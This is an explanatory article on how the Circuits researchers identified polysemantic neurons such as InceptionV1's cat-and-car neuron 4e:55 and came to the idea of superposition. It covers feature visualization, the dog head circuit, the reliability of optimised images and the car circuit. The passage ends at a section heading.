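# How the Circuits researchers arrived at superposition: polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 and CLIP, 2020 to 2021

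## What was the Circuits thread, and what did it mean by a feature?

One neuron in InceptionV1, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers who studied the neuron concluded that no trait shared by cats and cars explains this.

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose settings, the weights, are learned from examples. Its smallest working parts, the neurons, each produce a number, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. This is much easier if each neuron stands for one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the word polysemantic for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. They proposed that networks acquire such neurons through superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over neurons that also serve other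 features, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons.

### The thread and its authors

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Distill used "thread" to mean a collection of short articles, experiments and critical commentary on one narrow topic, with an open Slack channel where people could discuss the work and suggest articles. Earlier authors in the thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. Distill asked readers to treat the contents as early-stage exploratory research and acknowledged that the format might turn out to be a terrible idea.

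The thread had nine articles. It opened with an essay, followed by a catalogue of the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, two articles on neurons that detect curves, and others on symmetry, ways to display weights and how neurons group into branches. The last, *Weight Banding*, came out on 8 April 2021. Distill later went on hiatus, and another AI company, Anthropic, continued the approach in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series on language models.

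*Zoom In* has six authors, who all worked at OpenAI: Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. Olah wrote most of the text. He started trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018; Goh and then Cammarata extended the work, and Schubert analysed one family of neurons in detail. Olah presented the ideas before the essay came out, in a keynote on 21 October 2019 at VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualization. The programme of IEEE VIS (2019), the Vancouver conference that hosted the workshop, includes an abstract for the talk. The abstract compares the visualization of networks with the microscope and raises the question of what would happen if researchers took the features inside networks seriously as an object of study. It doesn't mention polysemantic neurons or superposition, so it doesn't help date that part of the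 thinking.

Goh, Olah and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* on 4 March 2021, a year after *Zoom In*. It examined the neurons of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images together with text. The six people who wrote *Zoom In* wrote this article with Chelsea Voss and Alec Radford. Distill published it outside the Circuits thread, and three anonymous reviewers assessed it.

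### InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network was built for ImageNet's 2014 contest, which required programs to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled images. Seven such networks combined won the contest, with the right answer missing from their top five guesses for 6.67% of the images. A single network run once on each image had an error rate of 10.07% by the same measure. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, so the network has many neurons for dogs, a fact that comes up repeatedly in the Circuits work.

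InceptionV1 was an old model by 2020, but it was small enough that a group of people could hope to go through its neurons one at a time. Distill put the count at around 10,000, which is an overestimate. In Szegedy and colleagues' table, the channels that the layers pass to one another add up to 5,808, or 7,280 with the narrow compression layers inside the modules. For superposition, the relevant number is the size of a single layer, which the table gives exactly.

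The network has twelve main layers. The first three are ordinary convolutional layers, named conv2d0 to conv2d2, and the other nine are "Inception modules", named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module passes its input through four parallel branches and places their outputs side by side. Three branches apply filters to patches of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 positions, and the fourth takes local maxima. In mixed4e, the layer with the cat and car neuron, the branches contribute 256, 320, 128 and 128 channels, 832 in all. "Neuron" in this literature means one such channel, and the Circuits researchers write 4e:55 for channel 55 of mixed4e.

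What a neuron computes is simple. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and replaces the sum by zero if it is negative. This last step has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. With $a_i$ for the activations (the output values) of the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ for the weights and $b_j$ for a constant, neuron $j$ has the activation

$$a_j = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\right)$$

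In a convolutional layer the sum also runs over neighbouring positions in the image, and the network applies the same weights everywhere, so a neuron that detects wheels detects them in the corner as well as in the middle. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

The 3×3 and 5×5 branches first squeeze their input into a few channels and then apply the larger filter, with a ReLU in between. When the Circuits researchers display "the weights" between two neurons in such a branch, they have multiplied the weights of the two steps together and ignored the ReLU. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this in the essay. Their pictures of weights are therefore a good but not exact approximation to what the network computes.

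### Neurons and directions

At mixed4e the network divides the image into a 14×14 grid and computes 832 numbers at each position. The numbers for one position form its activation vector, which you can think of as a point in a space with 832 dimensions, one for each neuron.

Reading a single neuron means reading one coordinate of that point. But nothing stops a researcher from reading some combination instead, say half of one neuron plus half of another, or a weighted sum of all 832. Every such combination is a direction in the space, and its value for an image is the projection of the activation vector onto it:

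$$f(x) = v_1 a_1(x) + v_2 a_2(x) + \dots + v_{832}\,a_{832}(x)$$

Neuron 55 is the special case in which $v_{55}$ is 1 and every other $v$ is 0. The layer has 832 neurons and infinitely many directions.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had already discussed whether individual neurons deserve special attention. One earlier group had found random directions to be as meaningful as single neurons, while another had found neurons to be interpretable more often than random directions. Olah and his colleagues found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did. Combining neurons could also give sensible results. For example, adding a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. But they admitted that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and they were unsure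 whether especially meaningful directions existed at all.

The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from other directions. This is one reason to start with them, but it doesn't prove that features align with individual neurons.

### Three claims

By 2020 the group had a position. *Zoom In* sets out three claims:

1. The basic units of a neural network are features, and features correspond to directions.
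2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits turn up in different models and on different tasks.

The first two claims include the idea that people can rigorously study and understand features and circuits. The authors called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's first two claims survive in modern biology, but his third was badly wrong. The authors saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even at the risk of being similarly wrong. They also meant the claims partly as advice on useful ways to think about networks, which makes them harder to refute than plain statements of fact.

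The support varies considerably between the claims. For the first, Olah and colleagues cited thousands of hours spent looking at neurons, after which they believed that the typical neuron is understandable. They knew this was contentious, since other researchers had argued that image networks rely mainly on texture, or that neurons which look meaningful are often misread. The best worked example against the sceptics is a family of neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each tuned to a different orientation. The researchers tested these neurons in seven ways. They generated images that excite the neurons, looked at the photographs that excite them, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to see one neuron stop responding as the next started. They also read the detection procedure off the incoming weights, checked which later neurons use the curve detectors,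 and wrote a set of weights by hand that closely imitated the originals. Few neurons in the network have been tested this thoroughly.

A circuit, in the second claim, is a part of the network made up of some features and the weights between them. If two features are directions rather than single neurons, multiplying the weight matrix by both directions gives the connection between them. The curve detectors are again the clearest example. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation are positive along the shape of the curve and small or negative around it, so the later neuron responds to matching pieces of curve at every point along the shape. The essay mentions superposition under this second claim, as something the researchers noticed while tracing a circuit for cars, rather than as a claim of its own.

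The authors said they had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim. They had seen curve detectors, and neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse detail, in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1. All four are image models, and both kinds of neuron are low-level. It remains open whether object detectors recur in the same way, let alone neurons that respond to both cats and cars.

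### Feature, pure, multifaceted, polysemantic

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning anything that takes an image and returns one number. Every neuron and every direction is a feature in this sense, whether or not a person can say what it tracks. More narrowly, a meaningful feature is one that genuinely responds to a property a person could put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear, though perhaps noisily. Claim 1, that the features in networks are typically meaningful, has content only because of this narrower notion.

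A latent variable is an underlying property of the scene, such as whether it contains a car, that affects the pixels but can't be read from any single one. A pure feature responds to one latent variable, and later authors mostly call such features "monosemantic". A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated latent variables.

The glossary also calls a feature multifaceted if it responds to several different cases, and defines polysemantic as a special case of multifaceted. InceptionV1 has a neuron that fires for dog heads whether they face left or right, and Olah and colleagues found that two separate pathways feed into it, one for each orientation. The neuron is multifaceted because left-facing and right-facing heads look quite different, but one concept covers both. The same is true of a neuron in mixed5a that responds to many kinds of ball. The cat and car neuron is also multifaceted,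 and it is polysemantic because its facets are unrelated.

So to show that a neuron is polysemantic, a researcher has to judge that the very different pictures it responds to are unrelated, and the glossary gives no test for that. Hardly anyone would dispute that cats and cars are unrelated. But if a neuron fired for snow and sheep, one researcher might see two unrelated things and another might see white, fluffy texture.

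### Two ways of looking at a neuron

The team relied on two main methods to find out what a neuron responds to. In feature visualization, the researcher starts from an image of random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would make the chosen neuron fire more strongly, adjusts the image slightly, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained patterns that excite the neuron but never occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore discuss several restraints, such as penalising fine-grained patterns, or shifting, rotating and rescaling the image a little before each step so that only robust patterns survive. The method's great advantage is that it shows what causes the neuron to fire, since everything in the final image is there either because it made the neuron fire more or because of the restraints. Photographs are harder to interpret because things often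 appear together in them, so a neuron that seems to respond to dogs may only respond to fur.

Dataset examples are real images that the researcher has sorted by how strongly they activate the neuron. They show how the neuron responds to the kind of input the network was trained on, and they cover the whole range from strong activation to almost none. Most importantly for polysemantic neurons, they can reveal a second kind of image that the researcher did not expect. Feature visualization tends to miss this because it usually produces one extreme example, which shows only one facet of the neuron.

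Researchers can partly solve this problem by optimising several images together, with a penalty for similarity based on which channels fire together in each image. For neuron 4a:143, a single optimised image showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. A varied set included images without eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But the penalty can also force in irrelevant details, including eyes, just to make the images differ.

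Olah and colleagues considered the two methods together "already quite a strong argument" about what a neuron detects. They were more cautious about what it does not detect. Even after seven tests of the curve detectors, they could not fully exclude a second kind of image that also makes the neurons fire, only say that any such image must be rare or have a weaker effect. It is therefore easier to show that a neuron is polysemantic, which takes only one well-documented unrelated facet, than to show that it is pure, which always depends on how hard someone has looked for other facets.

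## How was it shown that one neuron responds to both cats and cars?

Researchers had been finding neurons that were likely polysemantic for several years before *Zoom In*, but they didn't treat them as a separate phenomenon. Most were asking whether individual neurons are worth studying, and came across these neurons along the way.

### Mixed neurons before 2017

Christian Szegedy, the first author of the paper that introduced InceptionV1, had worked on this question a year earlier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the dataset examples of single neurons with those of random directions. Write $\phi(x)$ for the activation vector that a layer produces for image $x$, and $e_i$ for the direction that consists of neuron $i$ alone. The top dataset example for neuron $i$ is then

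$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $I$ is a set of images held back from training. The angle brackets stand for a projection, so here they just pick out the activation of neuron $i$. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$ and looked at the top images again.

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions. They did this in a network trained on handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. In both, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a neuron. In the digit network, one neuron responded most to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction was most active for digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaningful information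 is in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

The evidence for this broad conclusion was thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether the images in a row belonged together, and they looked only at the strongest activations, which they admitted doesn't explain how the network behaves on other inputs. People are also good at finding something in common among ten handwritten digits. They described one neuron as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight stroke. They didn't comment on the "or", though 4e:55 later became famous for that kind of description.

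Bolei Zhou, David Bau and colleagues examined the same question in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They scored each neuron by how well the part of an image where it fires overlaps with the part that people had labelled as containing a concept. They then rotated the activation space of AlexNet at random, which mixes the neurons together but loses no information. Interpretability dropped significantly in both networks they tested. If interpretable directions were common throughout the space, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, the rotated directions should have matched concepts about as often as the neurons did. For most of the concepts they displayed, the best single neuron also matched better than the best direction after rotation.

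So neurons are a better place to start than random directions. But a layer whose neurons are unusually interpretable on average can still contain some that respond to several unrelated things.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, had found two informative neurons using software that displays every channel of a network while a webcam films the user. The user can hold up an object, move it or cover part of it and watch which channels react. The network was a near copy of AlexNet. Channel 151, one of 256 in its fifth layer, conv5, fired for faces. The nine training images that activated it most all showed human faces, but it also fired for a cat's face and for lions. ImageNet has no category for faces, so the network had presumably learned to detect them because they help it recognize other categories. In the vocabulary of 2020,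 this neuron is multifaceted but not polysemantic.

Channel 2 in the same layer is harder to explain away. It responded most strongly to dog faces, and its top nine images contained no flowers. But when Yosinski and colleagues gave the network a photograph with a flowered blanket in it, the channel responded to the flowers too. The images they had optimised for this channel contained hints of flowers, but someone looking only at the top nine photographs would have missed the response. Dog faces and flowers seem about as unrelated as cats and cars. Yosinski and colleagues mentioned the case only in a figure caption, but overall they were surprised by how many channels detected something specific, such as text, fruit or faces.

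A year later Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune studied facets directly in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). For each facet of a neuron they averaged 15 photographs that belong to it, and started the optimisation from that average instead of from noise. In fc8, the last layer of their network, each neuron stands for one category, such as "restaurant" or "ostrich", and its facets all belong to that category. Neurons in fc6 and fc7, the two layers before it, tended to respond to a variety of concepts. Some of these neurons often produced the same hybrid image wherever the optimisation started, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, while others produced something coherent, such as an arch or a bird resembling a quail. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune offered no theory of this, and wrote that it revealed how little anyone knew about what such neurons do.

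### Neuron 4e:55 in 2017

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared photographs with optimised images for four neurons in InceptionV1's mixed4a layer to show what the optimised images add. They labelled each comparison with a question. The photographs that most excite 4a:6 suggest baseballs, while the optimised image suggests stripes. For 4a:453 the choice is between clouds and fluffiness, and for 4a:240 between animal faces and snouts. A photograph of a cloud can't settle the question because it contains both the cloud and the fluffiness. Optimisation can produce either one, and it produces whatever raises the activation.

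If a neuron fires for two kinds of object because they share some property, an optimised image should show that property without the rest of either object. The group later applied this reasoning to cats and cars.

Most images in the article maximise the activation of a channel at all positions at once, so different regions of one picture can show different things. To bring out further facets, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied on their penalty for similar images, with a measure of similarity that they borrowed from research on artistic style. For each image, they computed a table $G$ with an entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

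$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\, a_j(x,y)$$

Here $a_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$, so $G_{ij}$ is large if channels $i$ and $j$ fire strongly in the same places. The table records which channels fire together and ignores where in the image they do it. Two pictures of the same cat in different corners have nearly the same table, and a cat and a car have very different ones. The penalty, which they called the diversity term, adds up the similarity between the tables of every pair of images and puts a minus sign in front:

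$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_m)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_n)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_m)\rVert\ \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_n)\rVert}$$

The subscripts $m$ and $n$ number the images, and "vec" means writing the table as one long list. The optimisation maximises $C$ together with the neuron's activation, which pushes each image to excite the neuron in a different way from the others.

This produced four different arrangements of curves for 4a:97, and cats, foxes and cars for 4e:55. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that 4e:55 responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies, and called neurons like this "strange mixtures of ideas". They concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network, and then discussed combinations of neurons. They did not say why such a neuron would exist.

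The labels for this neuron changed over the years. In 2017 they were cats, foxes and cars. In 2020 Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and in 2021 Goh and colleagues listed cars and cat heads. Nothing suggests that the neuron changed or that anyone found an error in the earlier description. People named what they saw in pictures, and their names varied somewhat. In all three descriptions, the neuron responds partly to animals and partly to cars.

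### A shared feature or two separate cases

A neuron could fire for both cats and cars in two ways. It might detect a single feature they share. The obvious candidate is a pair of bright round spots placed symmetrically on the front, which could be a cat's eyes or a car's headlights. Or the neuron might detect two unrelated things, cats and cars.

Simplified formulas help to show how different these are. Suppose an earlier layer contains a feature $s$ for pairs of bright round spots. On the first hypothesis the neuron computes something like

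$$a = \max(0,\ w\,s + b)$$

and the cat and the car are both just ways of making $s$ large. On the second, the earlier layers supply separate evidence for cats and for cars, and the neuron adds the two:

$$a = \max(0,\ w_1\,\mathrm{cat} + w_2\,\mathrm{car} + b)$$

If both weights are positive and $b$ is somewhat negative, the neuron fires when there is enough evidence of either kind. Under the first formula, the neuron tracks one property, so it isn't polysemantic, although a person who looked only at the photographs that activate it most would think it was.

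The top photographs can't show which formula is right, because both predict photographs of cats and photographs of cars. Optimised images can help, since the formulas predict different ones. If only the bright spots matter, optimisation should produce pairs of glowing discs without the rest of a cat around them, much as it produced stripes for the baseball neuron.

Olah and colleagues reported that feature visualization of neuron 4e:55 produced images showing the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. They rejected the idea of "some subtle shared feature". Goh and colleagues gave a fuller argument a year later, in a footnote to the CLIP article. Whenever they had found a neuron that seemed polysemantic, they had considered whether it was responding to a shared feature or to two unrelated cases, and had usually decided with feature visualization. For 4e:55, they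 wanted to rule out the resemblance between cat eyes and car lights. One facet of the neuron was a globally coherent cat head, including whiskers, and another was the metal chrome and corners of a car. Neither the whiskers nor the chrome has a counterpart on the other object, so they concluded that the neuron was "genuinely OR(cat, car)".

The neuron's response to legs makes the case against a shared feature a little stronger than the footnote does. A furry leg has no eyes, so a resemblance between eyes and headlights can't explain why legs excite the neuron. A shared feature would have to be present in a cat's face, a cat's leg and the front of a car, and it is hard to think of one.

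"OR" is a slight simplification, because logical OR gives the same answer whether one or both of its inputs are true, while a neuron that adds its inputs would fire more strongly for a picture containing both a cat and a car. Neither the essay nor the footnote includes a measurement of how 4e:55 responds to such a picture.

A popular version of the argument makes the evidence sound more direct than it was. The LessWrong explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* uses sleekness as an example of a feature that cats and cars might share. If the neuron detected sleekness, generating many images that excite it should also produce other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers ran experiments like this and found only cats and cars. *Zoom In* contains no test with snakes or ferrets. The closest experiment is the diverse optimisation of 2017, which could in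 principle have produced a snake but didn't. That is some evidence against sleekness, but it is less direct than showing the neuron sleek objects and recording no response.

### The dog head detector

The dog head detector also responds to separate cases, but one concept covers them. Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds it.

The circuit spans four layers. The network assembles a dog's head from parts such as eyes, snout, fur and tongue, using two mirrored pathways that run side by side for three layers. One pathway contains neurons for heads facing left and the other contains neurons for heads facing right. For example, the weights into neurons that detect a head with a neck are positive for a head only on the side where it should be for that orientation.

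At each step, the pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other. In the final step, the network adds the two pathways together, producing neurons that fire for a head in either orientation. The weights in this step also depend on position. Left-facing heads excite the final neuron in a region extending from the centre in one direction, and right-facing heads in a region extending in the other, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

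Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases" because the network detects the cases separately and then takes their union. They were somewhat surprised that the network had learned to do this, because it could have used a cruder method, detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement and ignoring which way the head faced.

The mutual inhibition makes a practical difference, which a toy version of the circuit shows. Let $L$ and $R$ be the evidence at one position for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and set every weight to 1 or −1:

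$$L' = \max(0,\ L - R), \qquad R' = \max(0,\ R - L), \qquad H = L' + R'$$

If $L = 1$ and $R = 0$, or $L = 0$ and $R = 1$, then $H = 1$. If $L = R = 1$, then $H = 0$. The output is strong when exactly one of the two cases is present, which is the logical function XOR. The real circuit has different weights and, as Olah and colleagues put it, only some of this character. They also noted more direct routes from the parts of a head to the final neurons, which bypass the two pathways. Still, the toy version shows why a jumble with a snout on both sides would excite the final neurons less than a proper head does.

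The word "polysemantic" can hide the fact that this neuron and 4e:55 have the same logical form. For each, the network detects some cases separately, and the neuron then fires for any of them. The two neurons differ in whether the cases belong together, and you can't tell that from the form of the computation.

There are reasons to think it is more than a matter of taste, though. A dog's head can turn gradually from left to right, passing through every angle in between, and Olah and colleagues suggested testing the neuron with images of a 3D model rendered from different angles. No series of intermediate objects leads from a cat to a car. A network that has to tell about a hundred breeds of dog apart also benefits from knowing that there is a dog's head in the picture, whichever way it faces. No ImageNet category is made up of cats and cars, so a neuron that merges them loses a distinction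 that the later layers need and have to recover from other neurons.

The evidence for the dog head circuit is also different because it comes from reading the weights, which show two pathways feeding into the final neurons. For 4e:55, the essay shows optimised images but no weights. The essay's car circuit starts from a different neuron, in mixed4c. Olah and colleagues planned an article on the dog head circuit to test their account by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles in the thread is about it.

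### How far the optimised images can be trusted

Both the photographs and the optimised images support the claim that 4e:55 responds to cats and cars. The claim that it responds to them as two separate cases rests almost entirely on the optimised images, because the photographs are compatible with both hypotheses. The reliability of feature visualization therefore matters a great deal for this second claim.

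The diversity term can add details that don't help activate the neuron. Suppose the neuron responded only to pairs of bright spots. Every image in the set would contain bright spots, and the diversity term would reward any difference between the images. Optimisation could then surround the spots with fur and whiskers in one image and with chrome in another, even if the fur and chrome contributed nothing to the neuron's activation. The irrelevant eyes that Olah and his colleagues warned about in *Feature Visualization* are artefacts of this kind. This doesn't make the shared-feature explanation likely, but it does make a whisker in a diverse set of images weaker evidence that the neuron responds to cats than a whisker in an image optimised for the neuron alone.

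The method also gives some protection against the worry that the coherent cat came from somewhere other than the network. Some researchers keep their optimised images realistic by using a generator trained on photographs. The results look excellent, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the network under study and which come from the generator. For example, a generator trained on many pictures of cats might complete a pair of eyes into a cat's face. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mainly relied on simpler constraints that contain no knowledge of cats, so the information needed to draw the whiskers was in InceptionV1.

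The optimised images still don't show that cats and cars are first combined in neuron 4e:55. The optimisation works backwards through all the earlier layers, which contain their own detectors for animal parts. If 4e:55 received its input through an earlier neuron that already responded to both cats and cars, the images would look much the same. Examining the weights could distinguish these two cases.

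A commentary on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems makes a more general criticism. Researchers adjust the image to suit an objective, but they also adjust the objective and its settings until the pictures look good to them, without registering the procedure in advance. Because human approval is the feedback signal, the pictures will tend to be the kind that people find meaningful, such as a coherent cat head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published visualizations for every channel of the network in an appendix, so readers can at least check that 4e:55 isn't a lucky find among failures. The appendix doesn't address the criticism that they developed the whole procedure by looking at its output.

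Two later studies tested the method. In one, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict the behaviour of channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw either optimised images made by the 2017 method or photographs that strongly activate the channel, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing optimised images and 92% of the time after seeing photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who had seen photographs were also faster and more confident.

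The 82% supports the claim about cats and cars, because it shows that optimised images carry information about how channels respond to photographs, but the 92% counts against the view that they are simply the better tool. The experiment doesn't directly test the step that matters most for 4e:55, however. When predicting which photograph excites the baseball neuron, it makes little difference whether you think the neuron detects baseballs or stripes, since photographs of baseballs contain both. Optimised images are useful because they can separate the two, and a test on ordinary photographs barely measures that ability.

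Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) criticised feature visualization more severely in *Don't trust your eyes*. By adding small circuits to a network, they made feature visualization show an arbitrary picture without changing the network's behaviour on natural images. This is possible because optimised images look so unlike photographs that a circuit can tell them apart and switch to a different behaviour. They found that unmodified networks also process optimised images very differently from natural ones. They also proved that feature visualization can give reliable knowledge only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

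Nobody tampered with InceptionV1, so the first result shows only that the method can fail. The finding about ordinary networks is more troubling for 4e:55. If the network processes the optimised cat head differently from real cats, the details of that head, such as its whiskers, may reveal little about why real cats excite the neuron. The photographs independently confirm that the neuron fires for real cats and real cars, so the optimised images did not invent either facet, but the photographs can't confirm that the two facets work separately.

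*Zoom In* lists seven arguments for the curve detectors, but the published case for 4e:55 uses only two of them, optimised images and dataset examples. It doesn't include artificial stimuli, rewritten weights or a study of which later neurons use 4e:55. A fairly simple way to test the headlight theory directly would be to cover the eyes in photographs of cats and the lights in photographs of cars, and see how far the activation falls. Another would be to paste headlights onto something that is neither a cat nor a car. I know of no sign in either article that the group tried these tests, though eyes and headlights look alike enough that they might have been expected to.

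The method also cannot rule out further facets. Channel 2 of conv5 looked like a dog detector until someone filmed a flowered blanket and the channel responded to that too. Likewise, 4e:55 may respond more weakly to things that nobody has listed, so "cats and cars" is a minimum list.

### Counting such neurons

*Zoom In* does not report how many neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues wrote that networks often contain such neurons and that the typical neuron is understandable. Both statements could be true whether 5% or 30% of the neurons were polysemantic. A year later, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons in CLIP.

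Later researchers have tried to automate parts of the judgement needed for any such count. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) takes the images that most activate a neuron and calculates how much each lower-level neuron contributed to each response. It then clusters images with similar contributions, on the assumption that each meaning of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit. This reveals more about the mechanism than optimised images do, because it would show whether cats and cars activate 4e:55 by different routes. But the dog head detector also has two routes, one for each orientation, so separate circuits alone don't make a neuron polysemantic.

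*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) introduces a score for how polysemantic a neuron is, and still uses cat faces and car fronts to explain the problem. Null calibration compares the score with what chance would produce, which guards against people's tendency to see groups in any collection of pictures. The patch interventions change part of an image and measure the effect on the neuron, which is the kind of experiment needed to test the headlight theory.

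## How did a car detector lead to the idea of superposition?

*Zoom In* traces only one mixture of unrelated features through the weights, in a circuit titled "Cars in Superposition". The circuit starts two layers before 4e:55, with a neuron in mixed4c that appears to respond only to cars. The essay spends only a few paragraphs on this circuit but relies mostly on it to argue why polysemantic neurons exist.

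### From windows and wheels to dogs

The car neuron is 4c:447. Olah and colleagues drew it with three inputs from the previous layer, 4b:237, 4b:373 and 4b:491. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) say that these are the three neurons in mixed4b with the largest weights into 4c:447, and that they represent wheels, windows and car bodies.

Going by the channel counts in Szegedy and colleagues' table, 4c:447 belongs to the 5×5 branch. At each position in the image it therefore looks at a patch of 25 positions in the layer below, with a separate weight for every input neuron at every place in the patch. With $a_p$ for the activation of input neuron $p$, $W_p(i,j)$ for its weight at place $(i,j)$ of the patch and $b$ for a constant, the activation of the car neuron is

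$$c(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_p \sum_{i,j} W_p(i,j)\, a_p(x+i,\ y+j) + b\Big)$$

The neuron is excited by windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom. A wheel above a window excites it less than a wheel in the right place, so a heap of car parts should excite it less than a car does. The earlier caution about displayed weights applies here too.

Mixed4d could also have had a car neuron, perhaps a better one or just a copy of the old one. A channel in mixed4d with a positive weight from 4c:447 and zero weights everywhere else would pass the car signal on unchanged, using only one of the layer's 528 channels.

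Olah and colleagues reported that the network does something else. It spreads the car feature over a number of neurons in mixed4d that seem mainly to detect other things, in particular dogs. They drew three of these, 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417. In simplified form, each computes something like

$$d_k = \max\big(0,\ u_k\,c + \mathrm{dog}_k + b_k\big)$$

where $c$ is the signal from the car neuron, $u_k$ is a positive weight and $\mathrm{dog}_k$ is whatever evidence about dogs the neuron collects from the rest of mixed4c.

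If this reading is right, the three neurons are polysemantic in the same way as 4e:55, which is one layer later. Olah and colleagues did not check whether 4e:55's response to cars comes through these three neurons.

### Why the authors called it deliberate

A neuron might fire for both dogs and cars simply because the network can't separate them very well. Perhaps the early layers represent a dog's nose and a car's wheel similarly, as dark round patches, and the later layers never fully separate the two. Olah and colleagues asked readers to imagine a network like this, in which detecting cars and dogs is deeply intertwined. Polysemantic neurons would then be difficult to avoid.

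If InceptionV1 could not separate cars from dogs, none of its neurons would respond to cars alone. But it has such a neuron in mixed4c, and the mixture appears only in the next layer. The network had therefore already separated cars from dogs before combining them. "Zoom In" concludes that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate".

Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the network's errors. The argument supports the view that a layer with its own car neuron was easily within reach, but training produced a different arrangement. This suggests that the mixture helps the network, or at least does little harm. The circuit alone doesn't show which, and this leaves room for the rival explanations discussed in a later section.

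The argument depends on two observations, and both are less secure than the essay makes them sound.

One assumption is that 4c:447 really is pure, which is hard to show for any neuron. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for their curve detectors, but made no comparable case for the car neuron. One of the seven even counts against it. They had argued that the curve detectors detect curves partly because later neurons use them to detect circles, spirals and other things that involve curves, but the later neurons that use 4c:447 detect dogs. A sceptic could take this as a sign that 4c:447 isn't a car detector, but responds to some shape or texture that is also useful for recognizing dogs.

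I think the Circuits researchers' interpretation is still the more plausible one, since it is hard to see how windows above wheels could be evidence for a dog. Rajaram and colleagues also provide some independent support for this interpretation. Their method finds circuits from how neurons behave on photographs instead of from the weights. For each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, they multiply the activation of the earlier neuron by how much a small change in it would alter the later one, and average the result over a set of photographs. They then pick the group of neurons, a fixed number per layer, with the strongest connections to one another. On 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, the method recovered 4c:447 and all three of its inputs. But all the photographs showed cars, so the result doesn't show whether 4c:447 sometimes fires for dogs.

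The essay's other observation is that mixed4d has no pure car detector of its own. A result from Rajaram and colleagues complicates this. They ran the method on mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d with five neurons per layer, and it found additional neurons in all three layers, all selective for car features. So mixed4d does contain neurons that look like car neurons.

How much this matters depends on what those neurons do. Rajaram and colleagues illustrated them with the photographs that activate them most, which may not show everything a neuron responds to. A neuron can also be selective for a car feature, such as a wheel, without detecting whole cars. But if one of them detects only whole cars, the network kept a dedicated car neuron and also spread the feature over dog neurons, and it is much less clear that the spreading saved anything. Rajaram and colleagues treated the four neurons up to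 4c:447 as the original circuit and did not discuss the dog neurons.

### What the network might gain

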